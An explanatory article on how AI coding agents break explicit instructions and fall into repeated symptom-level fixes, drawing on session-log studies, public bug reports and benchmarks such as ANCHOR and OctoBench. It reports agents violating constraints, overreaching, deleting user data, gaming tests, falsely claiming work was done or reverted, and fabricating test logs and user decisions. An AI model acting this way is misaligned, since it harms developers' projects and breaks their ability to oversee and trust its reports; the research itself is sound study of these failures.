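# Instruction Deviation and Local-Fix Traps in AI Coding Agents

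## What the two failures are and how a coding agent works

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model (a neural network that generates text) to do software work. It reads a project's files, edits them, and runs commands and tests until the job appears finished. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two examples. People describe a task to the agent in ordinary language, and they often write standing rules too, such as which files to leave alone or which tests to run before saving work.

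Instruction deviation occurs when an agent, by action or omission, breaks a rule, limit or procedure that someone clearly gave it. The local-fix trap occurs when an agent repeatedly repairs the visible error but leaves the faulty plan, cause or program-wide logic behind it unchanged. A single edit can involve both failures, but they are distinct, and the difference is easier to see with an understanding of how a coding agent works.

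### The agent loop

A language model alone takes one input and returns one output, and it cannot test the code it writes by running it. *A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats this limit as the main reason for building agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a given goal.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for OpenAI's agent:

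1. Ordinary software assembles a prompt. It contains general instructions, a list of available tools, any project rules and the user's request.
2. The model generates text from that prompt. The result is either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, for example to list a directory or run the tests.
3. If the result is a tool call, the software executes it and appends the output to the prompt.
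4. The model receives the longer prompt and generates the next result. The cycle ends when it produces a message with no tool call.

Most agents also have the model write out some reasoning before each action. This pattern is called ReAct, for "reason and act". The tool output after each action is called the observation, and the ordered record of reasoning, actions and observations on one task is called the trajectory. In a typical trajectory for a request such as "fix the failing tests", the agent runs the tests, reads the error, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits one, and runs the tests again.

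The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so before every call the software has to rebuild and resend whatever the model will need. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) shows this with Ark, a small research agent whose main loop takes 18 lines of code. The resent text is the context, and its maximum length is the context window. Each file and error message adds to the context, so a long session can fill the window, and agents handle this in different ways. Ark resends only its four most recent steps, with a short summary of what it has already read and searched. Codex resends everything until the conversation passes a set length, then replaces it with a condensed version. Claude Code also condenses the conversation, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost when it does.

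The scaffold, or harness, is all the software around the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) lists four parts: the control loop, the tool definitions, state management and the strategy for filling the context. The paper also points out that when two agents behave differently, the difference may come from the model or from the scaffold, and researchers can't tell which if they change both at once.

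The model generates each action from the current context, which is relevant to both failures. After a few dozen steps, the newest item in the context is usually a tool result, often an error, and the rule or plan from the start of the session is far above it. This arrangement is common in ordinary coding agents, but whether the distance does any harm is an empirical question.

### Where instructions enter

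*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six places where an agent can receive a rule. The platform inserts default text that users usually cannot edit. A developer writes the system prompt, which sets the agent's role and general conduct. Each tool has a description of its use, as does each skill, a reusable package of instructions for one kind of job. The project has its own rule files, and the user's current request is the sixth place. These texts can conflict because different people write them and may not have checked them against each other.

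The project's rules usually sit in a configuration file, named CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex and many other agents. The file holds instructions a team would otherwise have to repeat, such as build commands, naming conventions, and prohibitions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) stresses that the file is plain text with no fixed format, and that no built-in check confirms the agent followed it. Unless a team adds separate tools to catch violations, a missed rule may go unnoticed.

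How the configuration file reaches the model also matters. OpenAI's interface gives every item in the prompt a role, with priority descending from system to developer, user and assistant. Both Codex and Claude Code deliver the file as a user message, below the system prompt. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reproduces the preamble that Claude Code puts before the file, which includes the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Anthropic's user documentation, *How Claude remembers your project*, describes the file as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. The two statements are compatible, because emphatic wording may make compliance more likely but cannot enforce it.

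The same holds for a plan. The scaffold's designers may write one into the system prompt, the user may supply one, or the model may draft its own; Codex has a built-in tool for recording and updating a plan. The usual plan for fixing a bug has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), which measured how closely agents keep to such plans, calls the plan "only *advisory* and without enforcement".

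The loop explains why. When the model requests an edit, the software may check whether the agent has permission to edit that file, but in an ordinary scaffold it does not check whether the agent has reproduced the bug first. If the model skips that step, the edit still goes ahead. The plan can affect the outcome only by influencing what the model generates next, and it competes with everything else in the context. In an enforced procedure, software outside the model controls the step. Claude Code's hooks, for example, are shell commands that run at fixed points, such as before every commit, whatever the model generates.

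### An example with money

A hypothetical online shop has a configuration file with three rules: store money as whole cents, convert to dollars only at output, and do not edit the formatting module. That module contains one function, which takes an amount in dollars and prints it with two decimals.

```python
def format_price(amount):
    return f"{amount:.2f}"
```

Two parts of the program call it. The receipt code takes the stored 1999 cents, divides by 100 and passes 19.99. The invoice code passes the stored 1999 unchanged, so a test on the invoice fails because the invoice shows 1999.00 instead of 19.99.

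The agent's task is to make the test pass. It reads the error, follows the call from the invoice to the formatter, and changes the formatter's last line to divide by 100. It reruns the invoice test, which passes, and reports the bug as fixed. But the receipt code already sends 19.99 to the formatter, so receipts now print 0.20.

The agent broke the third rule, which put the formatting module off limits. It followed the first rule, since the database still holds cents, and arguably the second, because all the dividing happens at output. But it missed that `format_price` expects dollars throughout the program, so every caller must convert cents to dollars before calling it. The invoice code didn't, and the correct repair is to add one division there, which breaks no rule.

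Neither the failing test nor its error message contains that fact. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that an edit in one file is correct only if it stays consistent with facts elsewhere in the project. The model may have those facts in its recent context or know them from training. The paper uses the term "coherence debt" for the facts an edit needs that come from neither source. In the shop example, general knowledge of Python from training can't tell the agent whether this function takes dollars or cents. The agent could have found out which by searching for the function's other callers and reading the receipt code.

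One bad repair becomes a trap when the agent keeps adding others like it. Suppose a user now reports the receipts that print 0.20. The agent returns to the formatter and adds a condition that treats whole-number amounts as cents and divides them by 100, but prints other amounts unchanged. Both complaints disappear. Then a customer spends exactly twenty dollars, the receipt code passes 20.0, and the receipt prints 0.20 again. The agent could then add another condition. Each repair removes the latest symptom and may make a failing test pass, but the faulty line in the invoice code still sends cents.

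Either failure can occur without the other. Without the third rule, dividing inside the formatter would have broken no instruction, but it would still have been the wrong repair. If the agent had instead fixed the invoice code correctly but also tidied a comment in the formatting module, it would have broken the third rule while leaving the program's logic sound.

### How other researchers draw the lines

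Terms vary from paper to paper. *Wink* (2026), on recovering from agents' misbehaviour, uses "specification drift" for both failure to follow the user's explicit instructions and changes the user did not request. The first is close to instruction deviation. The second overlaps with it when the user had set a limit on what to change, but it is harder to say whether an extra edit that nobody had ruled out counts. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) distinguishes what a developer instructs from what they intend, and records a breakdown only when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. By that standard, the edit to the formatter would not count until the developer noticed it and objected, even though it was a deviation from the moment the agent made it.

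The existing labels closest to the local-fix trap describe single patches. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, uses "wrong-layer fix" for a change that targets a symptom or the wrong component, and "partial fix" for a change that repairs one path but leaves an equivalent one broken. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) describes agents that patch the code that calls a function or displays a value when the error is in the called function or the code that produced the value. The shop example is the reverse, since the caller is at fault and the agent patches the called function. The right layer to repair varies because the fix belongs wherever the mistaken assumption is. Finding that place requires knowledge of both the caller and the function it calls.

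A wrong-layer fix becomes a trap when the agent keeps making fixes of that kind. Some of these traps look like what *Wink* calls "infinite loops", where an agent makes the same or similar tool calls three or more times in a row, or keeps editing one file without getting anywhere. In other traps, every edit is new and makes some test pass, which is hard to tell from progress when viewed from the outside.

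### Three problems that look similar

An agent can follow an underspecified request without deviation and still produce bad code. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes a typical case in which the agent follows the prompt, matches the local style and passes the available tests, but an expert in the field then sees that the code violates a policy nobody had written into the project. If the ban on editing the formatting module had existed only in a senior programmer's head, the agent could not have disobeyed it, but the receipts would still have come out wrong. Dong and colleagues treat ambiguous human instructions as a separate problem, for which an agent needs some way to ask what the user meant.

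Lack of skill is harder to separate from the local-fix trap, since both end in a wrong program. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) distinguishes failing to find the relevant code from finding it but choosing a poor repair strategy. It also describes agents that narrow their search too early. An agent that divides by 100 in the formatter could have written the same division in the invoice code. One test is to supply the missing fact, or to discard the failed attempt and start again from the original task. If the agent then succeeds, it had the skill, and its earlier approach was the problem. If it fails again, the cause is still unclear, because a second attempt can go wrong in the same way as the first.

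Deliberately gaming tests, usually called reward hacking, also produces a broken program that passes its test. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) defines it by purpose, as code meant to pass the tests by means other than a correct general implementation. In the shop, that would be a formatter that returns "19.99" whenever it receives 1999, or an edit to the test so that it expects 1999.00. Dividing every amount by 100 is instead a general rule based on a false belief about what callers send, so it is a mistake rather than gaming. Purpose is hard to establish from a finished patch. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses a definition based on acts, which includes special-casing known test inputs and editing the test files, but not merely reading them. Reward hacking and instruction deviation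 can still overlap, as when an agent rewrites a test against an explicit instruction.

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes behaviour close to all of these boundaries. Agents drop a user's constraint to get a surface result, such as a build that compiles, or remove an error with a destructive shortcut without fixing the underlying logic. The final code is rarely enough to classify such a case, so the trajectory and the original instructions are also needed.

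### When the instruction is the mistake

Configuration files go out of date, so an agent that always obeys them can make mistakes. Xu and Wu point out that a line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command, but its author may only have been recording how the code looked that day. If the team later moves to a logging library and forgets to update the file, the model still receives the old line as an instruction. It receives the current code as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower so that stray text in a file or web page cannot redirect the agent. Xu and Wu contrast the print() line with "Run the tests before you commit", which is a real rule. The agent could check the code to see whether a claim about how the project prints its messages is still true.

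Mohammadi and colleagues built tasks in which a written standard and the working code disagree, for example over whether to keep amounts of money as integer cents or divide them into floating-point numbers, which cannot represent most decimal fractions exactly. If the standard requires floating-point numbers, an agent that follows it makes the program worse. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) uses the term "blind obedience" for cases where a model follows an incorrect instruction that it can recognise as incorrect when asked separately. An agent that departs from a bad rule may be doing the right thing, but it would often do better to report the conflict and let a person settle it, because a silent departure leaves the bad rule in place for the next session.

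Obedience and success therefore need separate measures. The common measure of success is whether the final code passes a set of tests. In the shop, the invoice test alone would count the edited formatter as a success. A receipt test would expose the damage but wouldn't show whether the agent had obeyed the ban on editing the module. Huang and colleagues use the record of what the agent did to score each rule separately as passed, failed or not applicable. This kind of check would catch the forbidden edit. It would also mark down an agent that broke the rule by changing the formatter to accept cents, even if the agent corrected every caller to match and every price in the shop was right.

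## What records of real coding sessions show

Some developers publish the logs of their sessions with coding agents alongside their code. A log contains the developer's requests and the agent's replies, and often the tool calls in between. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected logs from developers who use Entire.io, a tool that records each session and links it to the resulting code. Other developers use SpecStory to export their chats.

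In May 2026, researchers released a study of logs from 20,574 coding sessions in 1,639 repositories. Some sessions took place in code editors with a chat panel and others at the command line. The researchers looked for breakdowns between developer and agent, and counted one only when the developer visibly pushed back in the conversation.

### How the pushback study found its cases

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, read the logs in three passes. In the first, it wrote a record of each suspected breakdown, with what the developer wanted, what the agent did, how the developer responded, and at least one quotation as evidence. In the second, it checked each record against its quotations and rejected any claim they did not support. In the third, it labelled the remaining records by symptom, cause, damage and resolution. The process produced 16,118 episodes.

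The second pass let through 56% of the records. Of those rejected, 35.68% were rejected because they contained a claim that the agent had failed to carry out some action. Many tools display edits and commands outside the chat, so the log may omit actions the agent did take. When the researchers ran this pass without the detailed grounds for rejection, 74% of the records got through, but 27 of the 30 extra records they checked by hand were false positives.

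Human checks found a precision of 0.93, so about 93 in 100 detected episodes were genuine breakdowns. The labels were less reliable, with an accuracy of 0.82 overall and 0.72 for causes. Two human annotators also agreed less on causes, with an agreement score of 0.65, than on who had resolved the problem, with a score of 0.93. When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated all three passes on 500 sessions, it found 362 episodes, compared with GPT-5.4's 340, and a similar distribution of symptoms. The symptom counts therefore seem fairly reliable, and much more so than the cause counts.

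Precision does not measure what the method missed, including mistakes that developers undid without comment. Developers probably complain more readily about a broken rule than about a small coding mistake they can fix in seconds, so the study likely overstates rule-breaking relative to ordinary bugs.

### What went wrong in the episodes

| Breakdown | What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
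| Constraint violation | Failed to follow an instruction the developer had stated outright | 38.33% |
| Misread intent | Filled a gap in the request in a way the developer did not want | 26.95% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Gave a false account of its own work, such as calling an unfinished task done | 22.58% |
| Faulty implementation | Attempted the right task but wrote incorrect code | 17.82% |
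| Wrong diagnosis | Blamed a problem on the wrong cause, file or layer | 11.56% |
| Overreach | Did work the developer had not asked for | 10.20% |
| Execution error | Issued a malformed or misdirected command | 2.87% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have two or more labels. They are percentages of episodes, so the first row does not mean that agents broke a rule in 38% of sessions. A session in which the developer never objected contributes no episodes, while a long session with repeated objections can contribute several.

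Constraint violation is close to instruction deviation as defined earlier, since it covers prohibitions, required steps and instructions that the developer had to repeat. The study has no label for the local-fix trap or for repeated repair, although *Wink* has one for agents stuck in loops. The nearest matches in the study are wrong diagnosis and faulty implementation.

A trap can begin with a wrong diagnosis. In one case, a developer's website would not build, and the error output named the source files containing the faulty lines. The agent replied that those files did not exist in the project and blamed stale settings at the hosting service, so the developer cleared caches and created placeholder files. The next build failed with errors in the same source files. The annotating model attributed 41.01% of wrong diagnoses to premature action, meaning the agent settled on an explanation before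 reading enough of the project.

Inaccurate self-reporting can leave a bad repair in place, because a developer who believes the fix worked has no reason to look further. In one episode, the developer asked the agent to verify a feature item by item. The agent reported that all 10 tasks were complete, but the developer's next action produced a database error about a missing column. In 27.56% of the episodes of inaccurate self-reporting, the agent had also violated a constraint, typically by reporting a condition as met when it wasn't.

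Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) provides a check on this category that does not depend on a developer objecting. Claude Opus 5 compared the agent's claims with the tool output in the same log and looked for overselling, meaning claims that would give the user too favorable a view of the work. The paper reports severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. This is compatible with the 22.58% figure, which is a share of breakdowns of any severity, while the 1.8% is a share of all sessions and includes only flagrant or damaging cases. In one severe case, the agent's tool for asking the user questions returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices, wrote them into a file of product decisions and committed it. The rate in Transluce's internal sessions was only 0.1%, so a rate from one group of users may not apply to another.

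The study's cause labels explain less than they appear to. The most common, "instruction-following failure" (36.49% of episodes), is a residual label for cases where the agent ignored a clear instruction and the log contains no more specific reason. Another 26.85% are marked "cannot determine". Context loss, where an agent contradicts something settled earlier in the conversation, accounts for only 4.30%, but this is weak evidence against the idea that agents follow rules less reliably as the context grows. A log can show that the agent broke a rule from fifty messages ago, but not whether the distance was the reason, so such a case could easily be labeled "instruction-following failure" instead.

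### Editors and the command line

Constraint violations made up 49.49% of command-line episodes and 32.26% of editor episodes, while faulty implementation made up 8.49% and 22.89%. Constraint violations were probably still rarer per message at the command line, because editor sessions had 0.132 breakdowns per developer message, against 0.051 at the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives very roughly 4 constraint violations per 100 developer messages in editors and 2.5 at the command line.

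The comparison could change again if measured per action, because people tend to delegate larger jobs to command-line agents and each message may set off more work. The two settings also involved different agents and tasks. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only SpecStory logs, which removes the difference between data sources, the gap in constraint violations narrowed to 44.75% against 32.26%. These data still cannot isolate the effect of the interface.

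### What the breakdowns cost

In 90.50% of breakdown episodes, the developer lost effort or trust but the project suffered no damage. In another 8.44%, the damage was easy to undo. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, a developer wanted to add passwordless login, and the agent changed the infrastructure settings in a way that replaced the store of user accounts. The developer reported that existing user data was gone. The agent's next attempt would have deleted the store again.

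Damaging episodes were more likely to affect the wider project at the command line (31.03%) than in editors (12.70%), for example through a commit to the wrong branch.

A resolution was visible in only 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99% the agent corrected itself. These figures show that developers caught many of the errors, but they don't show what proportion of all errors agents catch alone. An episode entered the data only if it contained visible pushback, so an agent that noticed and repaired its error before the developer said anything would seldom appear.

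### Whether the two failures occur together

If instruction deviation and bad program logic were two signs of one underlying weakness, such as a model losing its grip on a long task, they should turn up in the same sessions. The researchers tested for this with a statistic called lift, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

lift(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

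Constraint violations and faulty implementations occurred in the same session less often than they would if the two were unrelated. Their lift, which is the number of sessions containing both divided by the number expected if they were unrelated, was 0.71. For example, if 500 of 1,000 sessions contained a constraint violation and 200 contained a faulty implementation, about 100 would be expected to contain both, but a lift of 0.71 would mean that only 71 did. Constraint violation and wrong diagnosis had a lift of 0.75. Some other pairs occurred together more often than expected, including misread intent and overreach (1.39) and faulty implementation and inaccurate self-reporting (1.20).

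The researchers take this as a sign that following constraints and writing correct code are separate aspects of an agent's behaviour. That seems plausible, but pooling command-line and editor sessions could also explain part of the lift's shortfall below 1. Constraint violations were a larger share of breakdowns at the command line and faulty code a larger share in editors, so pooling lowers the lift even if the failures are unrelated within each setting. A rough calculation that treats the published episode shares as session probabilities gives a lift of about 0.92 from pooling alone, which would account for perhaps a quarter of the shortfall.

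The labels have the same effect. The study labels an implementation faulty only if the agent had the right intent and scope, and its instructions to the annotating model favoured a single label per episode. If the developer in the shop example complained only about the broken rule, the episode would probably be labelled a constraint violation, and the bad division might never be counted.

The result also depends on whether the calculation includes sessions without any breakdown. Leaving them out lowers the lift, because every remaining session must contain at least one failure. If four in ten sessions had a breakdown, a lift of 0.71 among those sessions would correspond to about 1.8 across all sessions, and the two failures would occur together more often than chance predicts. The safest reading is that when a session goes wrong, it tends to go wrong in one of these ways or the other. This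 justifies measuring the two failures separately, but it doesn't show that they have separate causes, or that an agent that breaks rules can otherwise be trusted to write sound code.

A session was also more likely to have a breakdown if the previous session in the same repository had one (probability 0.519) than if it did not (0.336). When two consecutive sessions both had breakdowns, faulty implementation followed faulty implementation 1.61 times as often as its base rate would predict. The researchers suggest that such problems recur until someone deals with their source, as they would in a local-fix trap. A difficult codebase or a demanding developer could produce the same pattern.

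### Fewer breakdowns, but a larger share of broken rules

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the overall rate of breakdowns fell by about 0.8 per 100 developer messages each month, on a straight-line fit. Over the same period, constraint violations and inaccurate self-reporting became a larger share of breakdowns, while wrong diagnosis, overreach and faulty implementation became a smaller share.

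Rule violations can become less common even as they make up a larger share of breakdowns. If breakdowns fell from 20 to 10 per 100 messages while the share that broke a rule rose from 30% to 40%, violations would fall from 6 to 4 per 100 messages. The trend therefore suggests that agents' obedience improved more slowly than their coding, and gives no reason to think that they became less obedient.

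Command-line sessions became more common in the later months, which alone could have produced the shift, so the researchers fitted the trends separately for each setting. Constraint violations still rose in both. Inaccurate self-reporting also rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant. Models, agents and users' habits all changed during those fifteen months, and newer models may have received harder jobs, so the researchers cannot use the logs to separate the effect of better models from that of different work. The logs also end before the release of the strongest models of late 2026.

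### How much of the agents' code developers keep

Baumann and colleagues used the same kind of record to trace what happened to the agent's code. As of September 2026, their dataset holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, and about 69% of the sessions used Claude Code. For each session that they could match cleanly to a commit, they replayed the agent's edits in order, tagged every line it wrote, and checked which of those lines remained in the committed version.

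Of the lines the agents produced, 59.4% reached a commit. Developers deleted 29.8%, and the agents themselves overwrote 8.1%, often after a developer told them to redo something. Excluding the lines that agents overwrote, 65.4% reached a commit.

Older figures from the first release of *SWE-chat*, in April 2026, are still in circulation. Its abstract gives 44% for both code survival and the share of turns with pushback, based on 6,000 sessions. The two releases describe different groups of users and tools, since the number of repositories more than tripled between them and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. The increase in code survival to 59.4% therefore does not show that agents improved by fifteen points in five months.

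Survival also doesn't measure correctness. Developers may delete good code after changing their minds, or commit bad code without reading it. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, 65.0% of its output survived, compared with 55.9% when people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues point out that this could reflect better output or less scrutiny. The repaired formatter in the shop example would have counted as surviving code until somebody noticed the problem with the receipts.

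Baumann and colleagues classed 45.7% of developers' prompts in Claude Code sessions as pushback, or 50.2% if interruptions are included. The May study drew on some of the same logs but found only 5 to 13 breakdowns per 100 developer messages. Different definitions explain much of the gap. Baumann and colleagues count a prompt as pushback when the developer corrects the agent, reports a failure, rejects the work or changes the requirements halfway through. "Actually, let's do it another way" would count even if the agent had done nothing wrong. The small model that assigned the labels also agreed with human judgements on only 79 of 100 test prompts when separating pushback from everything else. The 46% is better read as a measure of how often developers steer the agent than as an error rate.

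Agents did little to reduce the need for steering. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns.

The dataset also contains a fairly clear local-fix trap. In a session that scored 10 out of 100 for success, the agent kept modifying the wrong animation parameter, even though the user corrected it, and never checked the assumption behind its edits. Baumann and colleagues present this as an example and do not estimate how common such sessions are. They manually reviewed the 50 lowest-rated sessions and found that two other problems were more frequent: users interrupted before the agent had delivered anything useful, and agents did work unrelated to the request.

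Some of the worst sessions are probably missing, because Entire.io never publishes the log if a developer gives up and commits nothing. The average success score in the data is 73.2, and Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions were abandoned and scored zero. The developers in the data chose to publish their work, and about 16% of sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. Company codebases, with their private rules and older code, are absent.

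### Errors that agents hid

Public bug reports come from a different group, people with a grievance large enough to write up. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* collected 16,586 reports from the repositories of 13 models and coding tools. Three language models voted on which reports described a safety failure, which left 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 of them. Most of the failures date from the second half of 2025, and many involve Claude Code.

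Violations of constraints or instructions appear in 221 of the 547 reports (40.4%). This is close to the 38.33% in the pushback study, but both figures are shares of complaints, so neither measures how often agents break rules when nobody complains. The reports describe much more severe incidents than the session logs do, since few people file a public report about a minor annoyance. The researchers rated 326 of the 547 incidents (about 60%) as high or critical, whereas hard-to-reverse damage was almost absent from the session logs.

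In one report, a developer asked for a patch to a live web service with the instruction "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent edited a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The agent then claimed to have reverted the edit, but the change was still in place. The researchers found 86 reports in which an agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and 53 in which it produced forged evidence, such as a made-up test log. They call these deception and fabrication, using the terms to describe what the agent wrote without making any claim about its intent.

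More than 65% of the incidents arose while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software. This does not show that these are the riskiest jobs, because nobody knows how many such jobs went well. Some incidents involved what the researchers call "evasive repair", a fix that masks an error or failing test and leaves the bug in place. In their example, an agent responded to mismatched data types by commenting out the code that checked them. The researchers applied this label to only 13 reports, but they listed "reward exploitation", which is close to reward hacking, as a contributing factor in 122. For the second number, they had to judge causes from users' accounts because the reports rarely include a full trajectory.

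Another report describes a session with both failures. A user told the agent to keep the existing design of a data-collection component. The agent rewrote it, the new code crashed, and the agent made a series of repairs. It then invented a history of earlier commits to explain the crash. When the user confronted it, the agent wrote, "I kept trying different fixes without understanding the root cause." This describes the local-fix trap well, but it is weak evidence of what went on inside the model, because the model generated it from a conversation that already contained the user's complaints.

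## Benchmarks that score obedience to rules apart from task success

Session logs and bug reports mostly capture violations that somebody objected to. A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks and rules, so researchers can check each rule whether or not a user would have complained.

Most coding benchmarks only test the finished code, so, as in the shop example, they cannot show whether the agent kept the rules.

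*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measures success and obedience separately. It uses 358 tasks based on real GitHub issues, keeps the original tests, and adds about eight constraints per task, modelled on what developers ask of coding agents. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in the Cline scaffold, completed 43.6% of the tasks but passed every constraint check in only 19.0%. At least 24.6% of tasks therefore ended with working code and a failed check. A few of those failures may be excusable, because some tasks deliberately include two conflicting constraints, and an agent that rightly gives up the less important one still fails a check.

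The constraints had little effect on success. Without them, Opus 4.8 completed 45.3% of the tasks.

### How a checklist scores a trajectory

ANCHOR, like the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, uses the record of the run to score each rule separately. A program can do some of these checks using the list of changed files or the order of the commands. It is harder to write a simple program that checks whether the agent's closing summary is accurate, so researchers usually have a language model judge such cases. According to Zhu and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, AgentIF (2025), an earlier benchmark with 707 items, tested instruction following in agent settings but did not score trajectories.

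*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, first released in January 2026) applied the checklist method to 217 tasks across the Claude Code, Kilo and Droid scaffolds. The researchers wrote 72 tasks by hand, used a model to expand the set, and checked a sample of the additions. Each task centres on one source of instructions, such as the system prompt, a configuration file or a skill. The researchers also removed contradictions between sources so that an agent could in principle obey every instruction.

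The checklists were built from sixteen runs of a GPT-5.1-based agent on each task. GPT-5.1 then read the trajectories and proposed checks for every instruction that had reached the agent, including reminders that the scaffold inserts without showing the user. After duplicates were merged and people and a model jointly reviewed the checks, 7,098 remained, or about 33 per task. Human auditors judged more than 95% of a sample to be clear and grounded in the evidence. The lists could still omit mistakes that never came up in GPT-5.1's runs.

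Ding and colleagues had three models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) judge each trajectory and averaged their scores. On about 200 checks, chosen to include similar numbers of passes and failures, human experts agreed with the model judge 81.5% of the time and with each other 91.0% of the time.

About 79% of the checks concern format, style and policy. Most of the others concern whether the agent did the requested work, such as implementing a function. Ding and colleagues measured the gap between passing single checks and passing whole checklists, although they describe it as a gap between solving tasks and following rules. Their main results include no separate pass rate from a test suite, so ANCHOR is more direct evidence that agents can write working code without following the rules.

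### Single checks and whole checklists

| Model | Single checks passed | Tasks with every check passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 28.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1% | 13.0% |
| ChatGLM-4.6 | 80.4% | 12.7% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 80.3% | 9.8% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.8% | 9.7% |

Any imperfect agent will show a large drop from the first column to the second on a long checklist, so the drop need not be the sign of fragility over long tasks that Ding and colleagues take it to be. An agent that passes each of n independent checks with probability p passes all of them with probability pⁿ. With 20 checks and a 95% chance on each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

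If checks were independent, Opus 4.5 would have passed all of its roughly 33 checks in about 0.6% of tasks, but it did so in 28.1%. Failures tend to cluster, so some tasks have many failed checks while others have none. One likely reason is that an agent that never opens a required skill can fail both the checks on choosing it and those on following its workflow. Differences in task difficulty and checklist length would have a similar effect. ANCHOR shows the same pattern. Opus 4.8 passed 69.0% of all checks, at nearly ten per task, so independence would predict a clean checklist in about 3% of tasks, compared with the actual 19.0%.

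All-or-nothing scores also magnify flaws in the benchmark. Five engineers reviewed a sample of ANCHOR's constraints and judged 94% feasible. If the remaining 6% were spread randomly across tasks with eight constraints each, even a perfect agent could satisfy every constraint in only about 61% of tasks (0.94⁸). These scores are useful for comparing agents on one benchmark, but the 28.1% in OctoBench and 19.0% in ANCHOR don't show which of the two models is more obedient.

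### Which rules agents miss

Skills were the weakest category in OctoBench. Skill results are available only for Claude Code, where Opus 4.5 passed every skill check in 58.5% of the tasks that included them, and MiniMax-M2.1, second in the overall table, did so in 12.3%. Agents did much better with memory files, which hold notes and progress from earlier work, passing every memory check in 83% to 98% of the relevant tasks. For rules in CLAUDE.md, the range was 60% to 91%.

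In ANCHOR, agents satisfied only 41.0% of reporting constraints and 50.1% of workflow constraints, such as the order of steps. They satisfied 66.6% of limits on what to change and 68.7% of security rules, although the security figure is based on only 49 constraints. Zhu and colleagues point out that a cautious agent can often respect a prohibition by doing nothing, whereas a required step or report needs an action at the right time. The true rates for workflow and reporting may be even lower, because the model judge was usually more lenient than human reviewers when they disagreed.

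An agent may also obey a rule only because the rule matches its default behaviour. For example, an agent that always writes short function names will obey a rule requiring them whether or not it read the rule. Huang and colleagues tried to separate obedience from coincidence by running tasks with a rule withheld and recording what agents did by default. Where they lacked such evidence, they used their judgement to label whether a rule went against default behaviour. The 12 models they tested followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of all rules, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of the rules that went against default behaviour.

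Every model scored lower on rules against default behaviour than it did overall, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. Those rules make up about half of the overall score, so the gap between them and the remaining rules is roughly 12 points.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every OctoBench check in 16.7% of tasks in Claude Code, 7.8% in Droid and 4.4% in Kilo. Opus 4.5 scored 28.4%, 40.2% and 20.0% in the same scaffolds. These differences are hard to interpret because the mix of tasks also differed between scaffolds. The overall averages match these scores only if about four-fifths of the tasks ran in Claude Code, which would leave about a dozen for Droid.

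ANCHOR tested nine models on the same 358 tasks in two scaffolds, Cline and OpenCode. GPT-5.3-Codex completed almost the same share of tasks in each (37.7% and 37.4%), but passed 62.9% of the checks in Cline and 67.9% in OpenCode. The differences were much larger for smaller models. GPT-5.4-Mini passed 30.8% of the checks in Cline and 58.5% in OpenCode, while Qwen-3.5-Flash did better in Cline, with 48.4% compared with 34.3%. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), which tests coding agents over several turns, found that eight models generally followed instructions better in Claude Code than in OpenCode. A compliance score therefore measures the model and scaffold together.

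Most models in OctoBench also passed fewer complete checklists in longer sessions. However, longer sessions may involve harder tasks, so isolating the effect of length requires a controlled experiment.

### Long policy documents

The rules in these coding benchmarks are mostly short. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, with a median of 37. Its 65 tasks are office work in fields such as insurance, logistics and medical billing, so the results apply to repository coding only by analogy. A typical request is to handle the day's unread emails according to the handbook. The agent has to find the handbook among the company's files, work out which clauses apply, and act through simulated email, chat and calendar services.

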